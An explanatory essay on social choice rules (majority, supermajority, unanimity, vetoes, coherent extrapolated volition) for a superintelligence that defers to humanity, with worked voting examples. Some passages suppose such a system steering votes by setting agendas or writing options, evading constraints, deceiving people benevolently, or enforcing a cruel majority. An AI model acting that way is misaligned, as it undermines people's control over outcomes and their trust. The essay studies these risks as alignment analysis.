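# Majority rule, unanimity and individual veto as rules for a superintelligence that defers to humanity

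## What a superintelligence needs in order to follow a divided humanity

A superintelligence is an artificial system that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task. If its makers could get it to do anything they liked, a common view is that they should have it do what humanity wants. Under this policy of deference, the system lets human wishes decide what it does, even where it could do otherwise. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, traces much of the appeal to the intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so that a few engineers cannot impose their ethics on everyone else.

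But people want different things. If six in ten want some project and the other four dread it, a system told to do what humanity wants can't determine whether to proceed. It also needs a decision rule, a procedure that turns many people's wishes into either permission to act or a refusal. Majority rule is the familiar option, and unanimity is more cautious. Designers could also give each person a veto over certain kinds of action, weight votes by how much people care, divide up resources so that fewer decisions must be made jointly, or draw lots. The jurist Samuel von Pufendorf was already comparing majority, qualified majority and unanimity in 1672, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, and the field of that name began with Condorcet and Borda in France a century later.

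### Why the wishes alone do not settle it

A superintelligence that knew exactly what everybody wants would still need a rule for turning those preferences into a decision. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, three rules pick three different winners from the same rankings. Twenty-one voters rank four candidates, here called W, X, Y and Z. From best to worst, three voters have W, X, Y, Z; five have W, Y, X, Z; seven have X, Z, Y, W; and six have Y, X, Z, W. If the candidate with the most first places wins, W wins with eight, although the other thirteen voters put W last. If the winner has to beat every rival in a two-way vote, Y wins, beating W by 13 to 8, X by 11 to 10 and Z by 14 to 7. If each voter gives three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third, X wins with 44 points to Y's 38.

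There is also no best method, at least by the economist Kenneth Arrow's standard. He asked for a method that accepts any combination of individual rankings, turns them into a consistent collective ranking, puts one option above another whenever everybody does, compares two options only by how people rank those two, and does not simply copy one person. With three or more options, no method meets all five conditions. The political scientist William Riker took this to mean that government by the will of the people is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* reports that others think some of the conditions are too demanding. Riker's conclusion looks too strong. Arrow also assumed that nobody can meaningfully compare one person's gain with another's loss. If such comparisons are allowed, some methods meet all five conditions, including adding up everyone's welfare.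 But somebody has to decide to allow them, and "what humanity wants" does not settle that decision.

Developers of language models already face a small version of this problem. They ask people to judge a model's outputs, fit a scoring function to the judgments and train the model towards high scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that when the judges disagree about how a model ought to behave, the result amounts to a collective decision about what the model should prefer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should draw on social choice theory when they combine such judgments. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that equal weighting, consensus, lotteries and protecting the worst-off encode different priorities, so recording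 the disagreement more faithfully would not settle how to combine the judgments.

The need for a stated rule is perhaps clearest when a model makes one recommendation to a whole group. The model can correctly apply a rule it is given for combining the users' preferences. But if nobody stated a rule and it makes a recommendation anyway, the argument of *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) implies that it has also decided how to combine them. A superintelligence told only to do what humanity wants would be making that decision for everyone alive.

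### The parts of a decision rule

Baum splits the design problem into standing (whose views count), measurement (how the system finds out what they are) and aggregation (the voting rule that combines them). A system that acts in the world also needs a set of options to choose from and a baseline to fall back on, and these matter just as much.

A superintelligence that defers to humanity needs a rule for who counts as a voter. About a quarter of living people are under 15, and elections routinely exclude them. Future generations may vastly outnumber the living and cannot vote at all. If AI systems each got one vote, they could outvote everyone else, because software is easy to copy. Baum doubts that designers can leave such questions to the process itself, because a vote on who may vote already needs an electorate. American women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to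 them. The formal definition of a voting rule doesn't settle the question either, because it is a function from the votes of a fixed set of people, on a fixed decision, to an outcome, and doesn't specify how to choose those people.

A superintelligence that defers to humanity must also have a way to decide which wishes count. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes and asks for the wrong box. Giving him that box would satisfy his stated wish but would not get him the diamond. His extrapolated wish, the one he would have if he knew more and had thought longer, is for the other box. This case is easy because Fred would agree as soon as someone opened the box. Yudkowsky grades harder cases by distance, from wishes a person would readily accept once they were explained to wishes the person would find incomprehensible.

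Neither kind of wish is easy to determine. Some drivers think that people should drive slowly to save energy but speed anyway, so a questionnaire and a driving record would suggest opposite preferences. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, with results that range from valuing the future slightly more than the present to giving it no weight. He is also unsure that thinking longer improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

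The best-known scheme built on extrapolated wishes is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The superintelligence would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree and mostly leave things alone where they do not. In the example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later outline of the idea, nearly everyone would, on reflection, want not to end up as paperclips, but people might never converge on the best pizza toppings, so the system should prevent the paperclips and let people choose their own toppings. Yudkowsky intended CEV as a starting point, to be run on the people alive today, who could then replace it. Arbital's outline advises against using it for anyone's first advanced AI. A recent critique, *Position: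 Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), objects that CEV still defines correctness by what humanity would want, so the system would deceive people if their idealised selves endorsed a benevolent deception. CEV also still needs a decision rule, since somebody has to define how much agreement is enough.

A superintelligence would probably write most of the options that people vote on, because it would know best what is feasible. Whoever writes the options can steer the result without changing any votes.

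The last thing a superintelligence needs is a baseline, the outcome that holds if no proposal is approved and against which people measure their gains and losses. A parliament's baseline is usually existing law, but a superintelligence's is much less obvious. If nothing wins approval, the machine might do nothing, or it might keep running the hospitals and power grids that by then depend on it. Bargaining schemes sometimes use a random-dictator baseline, in which each person has an equal chance of imposing their wishes on everyone. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's argument that this baseline gives outsized and possibly fatal power to people who want others to suffer. The baseline also determines what counts as a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off than the baseline.

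### How many it takes to pass and to block

Once those parts are in place, the standard voting rules differ in one number. Majority rule passes a proposal if more than half of the voters prefer it to the alternative. A supermajority rule demands some stated share above one half, such as two thirds. Under unanimity rule a proposal passes only if nobody objects. The same number determines the size of a blocking coalition, a set of people whose joint objection is enough to stop a proposal. If a proposal needs k votes out of n, then n − k + 1 people can block it. For 100 people who all vote:

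| Rule | Votes needed to pass | Objectors needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 51 | 50 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 67 | 34 |
| Nine-tenths supermajority | 90 | 11 |
| Unanimity | 100 | 1 |

The last row stays at one objector however large the population grows, so one person among eight billion could still stop any action. Under unanimity rule, therefore, everyone has an individual veto, the power to block an action alone, and it covers every action. A narrower veto could cover only actions of a stated kind, such as anything the system does to the holder's own body.

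Abstentions can affect whether a proposal passes. If 40 people vote for it, 30 vote against and 30 stay at home, more people support it than oppose it, but it fails under the definition of majority rule used here because its supporters are not more than half of all 100 voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines unanimity as a quota of 100 per cent, which requires everyone to vote yes, so a single abstention blocks a proposal. Under a weaker rule that requires only that nobody objects, an abstention would not block it.

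Supermajority and unanimity rules also favour the baseline, because a minority can keep it in place even when a majority wants to leave it. This bias is sometimes intentional, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it may be justified in a jury trial, where the defendant is presumed innocent. It is unclear whether a superintelligence's inaction should be favoured in the same way.

### One hundred people and four outcomes

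The following example has 100 people, a baseline S and three options that the superintelligence could carry out instead. The numbers are utilities, which measure how much better or worse each person finds an option than S.

| Outcome | Each of 60 people | Each of 39 people | The remaining person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | +2 | −5 | −5 | −80 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 98 |
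| C | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 50 |

Majority rule picks A. The sixty like it best, so it beats S, B and C by 60 to 40. If each option is compared with S, unanimity rule allows only C, because forty people object to A and one objects to B. C is also the only Pareto improvement on S. B has the largest sum of utilities, while A has a lower sum than S, since the sixty gain 120 in total and the forty lose 200. One could also draw a person at random and do whatever that person likes best. This would give A a 60 per cent chance, B 39 per cent and C 1 per cent, since thirty-nine of the forty like B best and the one who loses under B likes C best.

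A two-thirds rule blocks A, which has 60 votes and needs 67. It passes B, which has 99 votes and then beats C by 99 to 1. Any threshold from 61 to 99 votes gives the same result. These figures were chosen to make the rules give different results, so they aren't evidence of how often real proposals resemble A.

Even under majority rule, the outcome depends on who counts as a voter, which options are available, and whether the vote uses stated or extrapolated wishes. Suppose the forty have twenty-one children who would also lose under A. If the children count as voters, A loses to S by 61 votes to 60. With the original hundred voters, majority rule picks B if A is not an option. Or suppose that eleven of the sixty would come to prefer S after thinking longer about what happens to the forty. A then beats S by 60 votes to 40 on stated wishes but loses by 51 to 49 on extrapolated ones.

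Unanimity rule is the most sensitive to the baseline. If A is already in force when voting starts, its sixty beneficiaries would lose from any change, so they veto every alternative, including a return to S. The other forty stay at −5, even though the appeal of unanimity is that nobody is harmed without agreeing to it.

The example also assumes that the system knows everyone's preferences, so nobody can gain by exaggerating a loss or misreporting a ranking. It further assumes that the units are comparable, so +2 for one person is the same amount of good as +2 for another. The sum depends on this second assumption, but majority rule, unanimity rule and the random draw don't, because they use only each person's own ordering of the outcomes. If the sixty felt their gains and losses four times as keenly as everyone else, A would have the largest sum, with 280 to B's 278. If instead the one person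 who loses under B felt things more than 33 times as keenly as the others, C would overtake B. Arrow thought that comparing gains and losses between people had no meaning.

We also assume that the AI is faithful. It does only what the rule permits, and it doesn't slant the options it presents or try to change what voters want. This assumption leaves out most of the engineering. Yudkowsky thought it was harder to design a system that doesn't accidentally wipe out humanity than to choose something good for it to do. He also warned that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail at the last step by giving the machine the wrong task.

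## The case for majority rule, and the tyranny of the majority

The best-known formal argument for majority rule comes from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May proved that, in a vote between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. The rule must give a result for every possible combination of votes (universal domain). It must treat voters alike, so that nothing changes if two people swap ballots (anonymity). It must treat the options alike, so that the result reverses if everyone's vote reverses (neutrality). Finally, a voter who switches towards an option must never harm it, and one such switch must be enough to break a tie (positive responsiveness).

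Every other rule therefore violates at least one of May's conditions. Unequal voting weights break anonymity. A two-thirds rule breaks neutrality, because it favours the baseline. Even a rule that requires more than half the votes very slightly favours the baseline, because the baseline stays in place after a 50–50 split, which counts as a tie in May's version.

For a superintelligence, neutrality is the condition most open to doubt. It is hard to see why a rule should favour either of two candidates for mayor, but much less obvious that it should be neutral between letting a machine re-engineer the climate and leaving the climate alone. May's theorem identifies what designers lose if they depart from majority rule, but they still have to decide whether the loss matters.

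There is also a moral argument for majority rule, which is that it treats people as equals. People who disagree about what a superintelligence should do often disagree in good faith, and nobody has credentials that everyone else accepts. So each person can fairly ask that their judgement count for as much as anyone else's. Under a two-thirds rule, 34 objectors can defeat 66 supporters, so each objector's judgement counts for nearly twice as much as a supporter's. This is perhaps the most persuasive argument for majority rule, because it doesn't depend on people voting well. But it also limits what a majority may do, because a vote that gets its authority from the voters' equality loses that authority if it enslaves the losers.

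### What voters can expect from it

A different argument is based on how often people get their way. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, compared rules by their consequences for a single committee member. Suppose a committee has five members, each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, a member gets their way if at least two of the other four agree with them. This happens in 11 of the 16 ways the other four can vote, so the chance is 11/16. Under unanimity rule, a member who opposes a proposal always gets their way, but one who favours it needs all four others to agree, and the chance of that is 1/16.

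| Yes votes needed, out of five | Chance that a given member gets their way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17/32 (53%) |
| 2 | 20/32 (63%) |
| 3 (majority rule) | 22/32 (69%) |
| 4 | 20/32 (63%) |
| 5 (unanimity rule) | 17/32 (53%) |

Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result, now usually called the Rae–Taylor theorem. The advantage of majority rule shrinks as the electorate grows. If eight billion people vote as though by tossing coins, each has about a 50.0004 per cent chance of getting their way under majority rule and a 50 per cent chance under unanimity rule. The advantage is much larger if people's opinions are correlated. Suppose the share of people who favour a proposal is equally likely to be anything from none to all. Each person then gets their way three times in four under majority rule and half the time under unanimity rule.

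The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If stakes differ, weighting votes by stake produces more total welfare. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, let the strength of people's preferences vary and found that when preferences are correlated, some other rules can be better for everybody. Ordinary elections partly correct for differing stakes because people can stay at home. According to *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare*, majority rule maximises total welfare in large elections if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, because the side with more at stake turns out at a higher rate. If a superintelligence read everyone's wishes directly and applied majority rule, turnout would no longer make this correction, and a weak preference would count as much as a strong one.

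The assumption of an even chance is shakier still, because someone in a lasting minority doesn't have one, and majority rule gives people a reason to form blocs. Rae pointed out that three members of the committee of five can agree to vote together and decide their shared position by majority among themselves. Each of them then gets their way 12 times in 16 instead of 11. The two outsiders no longer affect the outcome, and get their way only 8 times in 16. Rae also argued that factions can exploit people under other rules.

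Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority rule because it implies that majorities tend to be right on questions with a correct answer, such as whether some technology is safe. If each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, and they err independently, a majority of three voters is right 51.5 per cent of the time. This rises to about 74 per cent for 1,001 voters and nearly 98 per cent for 10,001. But if each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. When each is right only 49 per cent of the time, a majority of 10,001 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

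The jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently is demanding. If voters all copy a few opinion leaders, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, they are collectively no more reliable than a small number of independent people. Something similar would probably happen if everyone got their facts from the same superintelligence. A superintelligence also presumably knows the facts better than voters do, so it has little reason to poll them about safety. The theorem supports deference only if people are good judges of something the machine judges poorly, perhaps which ends are worth pursuing. The theorem also requires a correct answer, and it is disputed whether such questions have one.

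### When majorities go round in a circle

These arguments mostly concern choices between two options. With three, majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo must decide whether a superintelligence works first on ageing, energy or space travel. Ana prefers ageing, then energy, then space. Ben prefers energy, then space, then ageing. Cleo prefers space, then ageing, then energy. By two votes to one, ageing beats energy, energy beats space, and space beats ageing. So whatever they choose, two of the three would prefer the same alternative.

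Whoever sets the order of votes can then pick the winner. If the first vote is between energy and space, energy wins it and then loses to ageing. Starting with ageing against energy makes space the final winner, and starting with space against ageing makes energy the final winner. A superintelligence that sets the agenda would have this power even if it reported every vote accurately.

How often this would happen is less clear. If every combination of rankings is equally likely, cycles are probable in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. They disappear if the options lie on a line, like tax rates, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Dasgupta and Maskin show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that majority rule satisfies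 five standard conditions across a wider class of preference patterns than essentially any other voting rule. Cycles are therefore a weak reason to prefer another voting method.

Voting cycles are likely to matter most when people divide things up, which a superintelligence would presumably do a great deal. Suppose three people share 99 units by majority vote. Ana and Ben take 49.5 each and leave Cleo with nothing. Cleo can then offer Ana 60 and keep 39, and the two of them outvote Ben, who can make an offer of his own. Whatever the division, some majority would gain by overturning it. This makes it hard to reach a stable decision, but it protects minorities, because today's losers can usually win over someone in the majority by offering them a larger share.

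### Fifty-one per cent with a superintelligence

That protection depends on the majority being able to split. Thomas Cederborg's essay *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes a case where it can't. The essay defines a Condorcet AI as a powerful system that acts on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people and always picks an option that beats every other in a two-way vote, if one exists. Suppose 51 per cent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible. The bloc's first choice beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so a Condorcet AI would hurt the minority as much as it could.

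A majority bloc wins however mild its wish is. If each of 51 people gains 0.1 units of satisfaction and each of the other 49 loses 1,000, the vote is still 51 to 49. Letting people vote on lotteries between outcomes would not help, because the bloc would choose the lottery that delivers its favourite outcome with certainty.

Bare majorities exist in every democracy and rarely do anything like this. Cederborg argues that this is because nobody in ordinary politics can suddenly start oppressing 49 per cent of the population without sacrifice or risk. Suppose each member of the bloc would lose 100 units in a civil war. Even a one in 500 chance of war then means an expected loss of 0.2 units each, twice what each gains from the cruelty, so they would vote against the cruelty. If a superintelligence prevents any revolt, the chance of war is close to zero and the same people would vote in favour.

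Other restraints on majorities would go too. Repression today requires many police, soldiers and clerks, some of whom sympathise with the victims or refuse to take part. A machine that does the work itself doesn't need them. Elected offices also have limited powers, whereas a Condorcet AI carries out whatever wins. Shifting alliances may not survive extrapolation either. Cederborg thinks extrapolation and clever AI change how people coordinate, which makes solid majorities a more serious possibility, especially if many people value sharing the majority's values for its own sake. A member of such a majority wouldn't defect for 60 units.

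Probably 51 per cent of humanity doesn't want to torture the rest, and would want it even less after long reflection. But majority rule itself would do nothing to stop them if they did, so people's safety would depend entirely on what the majority turns out to want.

A majority can also do serious damage without being cruel. Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), argue that a majority could ban goods that it doesn't especially value but that a minority values highly. Their analogy, in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, is the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelics in most rich countries. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could argue that these laws ban the best goods money can buy. A similar ban could also prevent a minority that cared intensely about some use of distant galaxies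 from trading with the majority for permission. This failure seems more likely than Cederborg's, since it requires only mild distaste, and majorities already pass laws based on mild distaste.

### What happened when voters decided

The most direct evidence on how minorities fare when voters decide comes from Switzerland, in *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2019). Immigrants there apply to their municipality for citizenship, and municipalities typically decided by referendum until Federal Court rulings forced them to hand the decision to elected councils. Because judges imposed the change, it is less likely to reflect friendlier local attitudes towards immigrants. Using data from about 1,400 municipalities for 1991 to 2009, Hainmueller and Hangartner found that naturalisation rates rose by about 60 per cent once politicians decided, so a rate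 of 2 per cent a year would become 3.2 per cent.

An earlier version of the study, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2012), suggests one reason is that voters face no consequences for arbitrarily rejecting a qualified applicant, whereas councillors have to justify their decisions formally. The ballots look discriminatory. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner, 2013) used the official descriptions of applicants that voters received before each referendum, and found that country of origin mattered more than any other characteristic, including language skills. Hainmueller and Hangartner (2011) report that the share of "no" votes was about 40 per cent higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer northern and western European countries. At that rate, an applicant whom 36 per cent of voters would otherwise have opposed is opposed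 by just over 50 per cent, and so is rejected.

Yet in a 2008 poll cited in Washington Monthly's *Xenophobia and Citizenship in Switzerland* (2013), 88 per cent of Swiss voters said that naturalisation decisions should not discriminate by country of origin. A superintelligence deferring to the majority would treat the applicants alike if it followed the poll, but not if it followed the secret ballots.

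The Swiss result is weaker evidence against majority rule than it looks. Elected councils usually decide by majority too, so the change was in who voted and whether they had to give reasons. The applicants were also foreigners with no vote, rather than an outvoted minority, so the case is partly about who counts as a voter.

American ballot measures come closer to the classic worry, because the minority can vote on them but is outvoted. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, examined over three decades of these measures to test whether direct democracy promotes majority tyranny. *Do Popular Votes on Rights Create Animosity Toward Minorities?* reports Gamble's finding that initiatives restricting minorities' civil rights passed at a much higher rate than the comparison initiatives. Its examples include Californian votes to repeal fair access to housing and to bar illegal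 immigrants from public services.

This comparison needs care because sponsors choose what goes on the ballot, so a high pass rate may partly reflect their choosing measures they expected to pass. The pass rate also doesn't show that legislatures would have treated minorities any better. In a newspaper article about California, Dyck and Lascher point out that restrictive zoning laws limited minority rights too. They found only one Californian initiative meant to expand civil rights, a 1951 equal-opportunity measure, and voters rejected it by a wide margin.

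Hajnal and Louch, in *Are There Winners and Losers*, examine how often each ethnic group in California votes for the winning side. The odds change markedly on initiatives about race or ethnicity, such as affirmative action or bilingual education, where Latinos and Asian Americans were considerably less likely than white voters to be on the winning side. So the danger seems to lie more in particular subjects than in majority voting in general, which suggests taking those subjects off the ballot.

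The campaign can also do harm. Donovan used surveys from before and after the 2004 campaigns for state "Defense of Marriage" amendments, and argues in *Campaigns for ballot initiatives on minority rights may increase animosity* that promoting such measures can stigmatise the minority concerned. A campaign may therefore create some of the hostility that the vote then counts. A superintelligence that worked out people's wishes without a campaign might avoid adding to the hostility, but it would still count any that already existed.

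### Repairs, and whether they leave majority rule standing

Supporters of majority rule rarely defend it without limits. Whether a limited version still counts as majority rule depends on the definition. The encyclopedia entry *Majority Rule* describes a simple sense, in which all votes count equally and no minority can override a majority. In a stricter sense, a minority can't even check a majority, so any majority vote is final.

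One repair is to settle votes partly by chance. Cederborg argues that the mildly cruel 51 per cent would then back down at once, because the 49 per cent might win and ignore them. But this brings back the random-dictator baseline, which gives power to people who want others to suffer. It also isn't majority rule in either sense, since a minority sometimes gets to decide for everyone.

Yudkowsky proposed a different check, for what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose 90 per cent of people, even after ideal reflection, would accept a world in which they themselves have rights but may create artificial people and hurt them. The people who built the superintelligence are in the horrified minority. They don't want to seize control, but they also don't want to hand it to a majority that would allow this.

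Under the proposed procedure, the system first works out the CEV of everyone alive. It then works out the CEV of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, which can approve or reject the first result but not amend it. If the contributors' CEV approves, the system goes ahead. If it rejects the result, the system starts again with everybody, but discards the parts of people's extrapolated thinking that, given unchecked power, would not care about anyone else's wishes or welfare. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback too, and if it rejects that as well, the system shuts down safely and people rethink.

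Most of the details are meant to stop people from using the check to bargain. When the system works out what people want, it ignores any worries they have about the check. It also excludes any preference the contributors might have for the fallback, so they judge only whether the plan is too horrible to allow. If someone complains that the fallback leaves out their ruthless side, Arbital's answer is that a person who thinks it fine to act unilaterally has no grounds to object when others do.

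The procedure could stop Cederborg's 51 per cent, but only if the contributors find the plan intolerable. If 90 per cent of humanity is selfish in this way, the contributors may well be too, and the people whom the plan would hurt have no vote of their own. The contributors may also disagree, so their CEV needs its own decision rule. The procedure is also hard to describe as majority rule. A thousand contributors would be about one person in eight million, yet they could block everyone else with their first "no", which violates majority rule in the strict sense. The fallback can then produce an outcome that the majority didn't choose, and contributors get an extra say weighted by contribution, so the procedure isn't majority rule in the simple sense either.

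A more familiar safeguard is entrenched rights. Designers could list things that the superintelligence may not do to anyone, whatever the majority wants. This fits well with the argument from equal standing, because people can't go on voting as equals if a vote can strip some of them of everything. Such rights check the majority without letting a minority impose a plan of its own, so they are compatible with majority rule in the simple sense but not in the strict one. If a majority can amend the list, a determined one can remove the protections, but if nobody can amend it, the opinions of the designers who wrote it bind everyone indefinitely.

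A superintelligence makes this harder in two ways. Cederborg argues that a clever AI would be good at getting around constraints, so a person's safety depends mostly on the AI's goals for them. If it still aims at whatever the 51 per cent want, and they want the others to suffer, it will look for cruel acts that nobody thought to forbid. The second difficulty follows from Moorhouse and MacAskill's worry about bans. People can list worship and speech for protection because they already know they value them, but they can't easily list goods that don't exist yet, which a majority is most likely to ban without noticing the loss.

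Supermajority rules don't need a list, and some people would use them only for permanent acts. A two-thirds rule would stop Cederborg's bloc. It is still majority rule in the simple sense, but not in the strict one, because a minority can check the majority. But Hajnal and Louch warn that a higher threshold for passing initiatives may backfire where minority groups want to pass them. If a minority is already mistreated under the baseline, a two-thirds rule makes the mistreatment harder to end.

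A supermajority rule also protects only minorities large enough to block a vote. In a group of 100, a two-thirds rule does nothing for a united minority of 33. Protecting a minority of ten requires a threshold of 91 votes, and protecting a single person requires unanimity.

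## The case for acting only on unanimous or Pareto-improving choices

Some economists have treated unanimity as the ideal since the 1890s, even though it sounds hopelessly impractical for eight billion people. They argue that if a plan does more good than harm, the people who gain from it can afford to compensate the people who lose, and then nobody has a reason to object. If somebody still objects after every attempt at compensation, the plan probably wasn't worth carrying out.

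The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell made this argument about taxes in 1896. Glassmann and Sauermann (2012) explain in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules* that the propertied classes then controlled Sweden's parliament, and that indirect taxes fell hardest on people with low incomes. Wicksell wanted parliament to vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it. According to Filoso (2026), in *The Impossible Unanimity*, the package would pass only if everyone, or nearly everyone, approved.

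Suppose a project costs 90 and is worth 60, 40 and 20 to three people. If they split the cost equally, the third person pays 30 for something worth 20 and objects. If they pay 50, 30 and 10 instead, each comes out 10 ahead. A split that benefits everyone exists whenever the total benefit exceeds the cost. *Knut Wicksell* (Thomas, 2023) quotes Wicksell's conclusion that failure to find such a split is the only possible proof that the spending isn't worthwhile. Majority rule doesn't require a split that benefits everyone. If the project were worth 35 to each of two people and nothing to the third, the two could pass it with equal shares, although it costs 90 and is worth only 70 in total.

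Compensation also changes the result in the earlier example of 100 people. Unanimity rule blocked option B because one person lost 1 while the other ninety-nine gained 1 each. If people can transfer their gains like money, each of the ninety-nine can give up 0.02, so the remaining person receives 1.98. All hundred then end up 0.98 above the baseline, nearly twice what option C offers them. Payments can't make option A acceptable to everyone, because its losers lose more than its winners gain. So unanimity rule is much less obstructive when a proposal can include payments, and it still blocks plans that do more harm than good.

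Wicksell even expected the state to do more under his rule. Thomas quotes his prediction that much of the bitter opposition to useful public institutions would disappear once people knew they would never pay more than they had agreed to. Opposition to building a superintelligence might likewise weaken if people knew it couldn't act at their expense.

He did not insist on literal unanimity, though. He counted obstruction by a minority with a veto as a political injustice, and Filoso reports that he would settle for very large majorities, such as three quarters or seven eighths.

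### The cheapest threshold

Buchanan and Tullock tried to determine how far to relax unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine someone choosing a voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they will be on. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, this person weighs two kinds of cost that both depend on how many people must agree before the group can act.

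External costs are what a person expects to lose through other people's decisions. They are highest when any one person can order the whole group to act. For example, if anyone in a town can have their street repaired at taxpayers' expense, people will order too many repairs. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody will agree to a decision that harms them.

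Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise slowly at first, then very steeply, as more people are required to agree. People trying to form a majority can replace a member who demands too much. Under unanimity they can't replace anyone, so each person can demand the entire benefit in return for their consent. The chapter suggests that bargaining costs "might approach infinity" in large groups. Requiring slightly less than unanimity makes agreement much easier. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, gives the example of towns where 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules. Winning over 80 per cent of the owners is far easier than winning over all of them.

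The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost. Suppose that in a group of 100, a rule requiring k votes has an external cost of (100 − k)²/100 and a decision cost of 300/(101 − k). These formulas are invented, but they have the shapes Buchanan and Tullock describe.

| Votes needed | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0 | 3.0 | 101.0 |
| 51 | 24.0 | 6.0 | 30.0 |
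| 67 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 19.7 |
| 76 | 5.8 | 12.0 | 17.8 |
| 91 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 300.0 | 300.0 |

Total cost is lowest here at a threshold of 76 votes. Majority rule has no special status in this model, and the lowest-cost threshold depends on the two curves. If external costs were ten times as high, for instance, that threshold would rise to 89.

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* concludes that people would want something close to unanimity for decisions that change their basic rights, especially property rights, because being outvoted could harm them so much. They would accept lower thresholds for ordinary public business such as schooling, policing and mosquito control. On this view, a superintelligence should not have one threshold for everything it does.

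### If bargaining were nearly free

A superintelligence could presumably lower decision costs by negotiating with everyone on Earth at once and drafting a package of payments for each person. In the model, these costs are the only reason to accept less than unanimity. The chapter *The Rule of Unanimity* says that if they were negligible, a rational person should always support unanimous consent.

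But even if bargaining is nearly free, unanimity may not be the rule with the lowest total cost. If decision costs in the worked example fall to a hundredth of their old level, the threshold with the lowest total cost rises only from 76 votes to 95. Unanimity has the lowest total cost only if decision costs fall by a factor of more than 15,000, because the formula assigns a tiny external cost to rules that let the group overrule just one or two people.

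That part of the formula is doubtful for a superintelligence, which could do something dreadful to the one person it is allowed to overrule. If every rule short of unanimity carries an extra external cost of 5 for this reason, cutting decision costs to a hundredth is enough to give unanimity the lowest total cost, at 3 against 5.75 for the next-best rule. So the case for unanimity depends both on how badly the few people who can be overruled could fare and on how easy bargaining becomes.

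It also isn't clear that a superintelligence would remove every decision cost. It would save people hours of meetings. It might also stop them from hiding what they would really accept in order to get a larger share, a problem *The Costs of Decision-Making* describes. Ordinary institutions can't fully solve this problem. Filoso cites theorems showing that no procedure for funding public goods can at once be efficient, give people no reason to lie and balance its budget. A similar limit applies even to a trade between one buyer and one seller if they can also refuse to take part. These theorems assume that people's preferences are private, so they would not apply to a system that could read everyone's wishes accurately.

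Stubbornness is harder to remove, because you can refuse anything less than 50 even if everybody knows you would gladly accept 10. Your refusal blocks the plan if the superintelligence needs your consent. If it only checks whether the plan would leave you better off than the baseline, refusing achieves nothing, but the system then acts after you have told it not to. Economists often treat unanimity and Pareto improvement as equivalent because they can't observe people's preferences directly and have to rely on consent. For a machine that can observe them, these are two different rules, and its designers would have to choose between them.

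Easier bargaining also can't produce a deal where none exists. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that if the common good were easy to identify and everyone wanted to promote it, people could leave all decisions to a reliably benevolent dictator and do without democracy. The chapter's defence of democratic institutions assumes that people's interests differ. A faithful superintelligence would not remove that reason for democracy, because people's interests would still differ after it had measured them perfectly.

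### How CEV falls short of unanimity

Coherent extrapolated volition also depends on agreement, but it requires less than unanimity. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with no strong disagreement. He says this isn't a majority vote, because a weak and muddled preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent.

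"Muddled" here means self-contradictory, like wanting a banana only while you don't have one. A wish also counts for less if it is hard to predict or very far from what the person thinks now.

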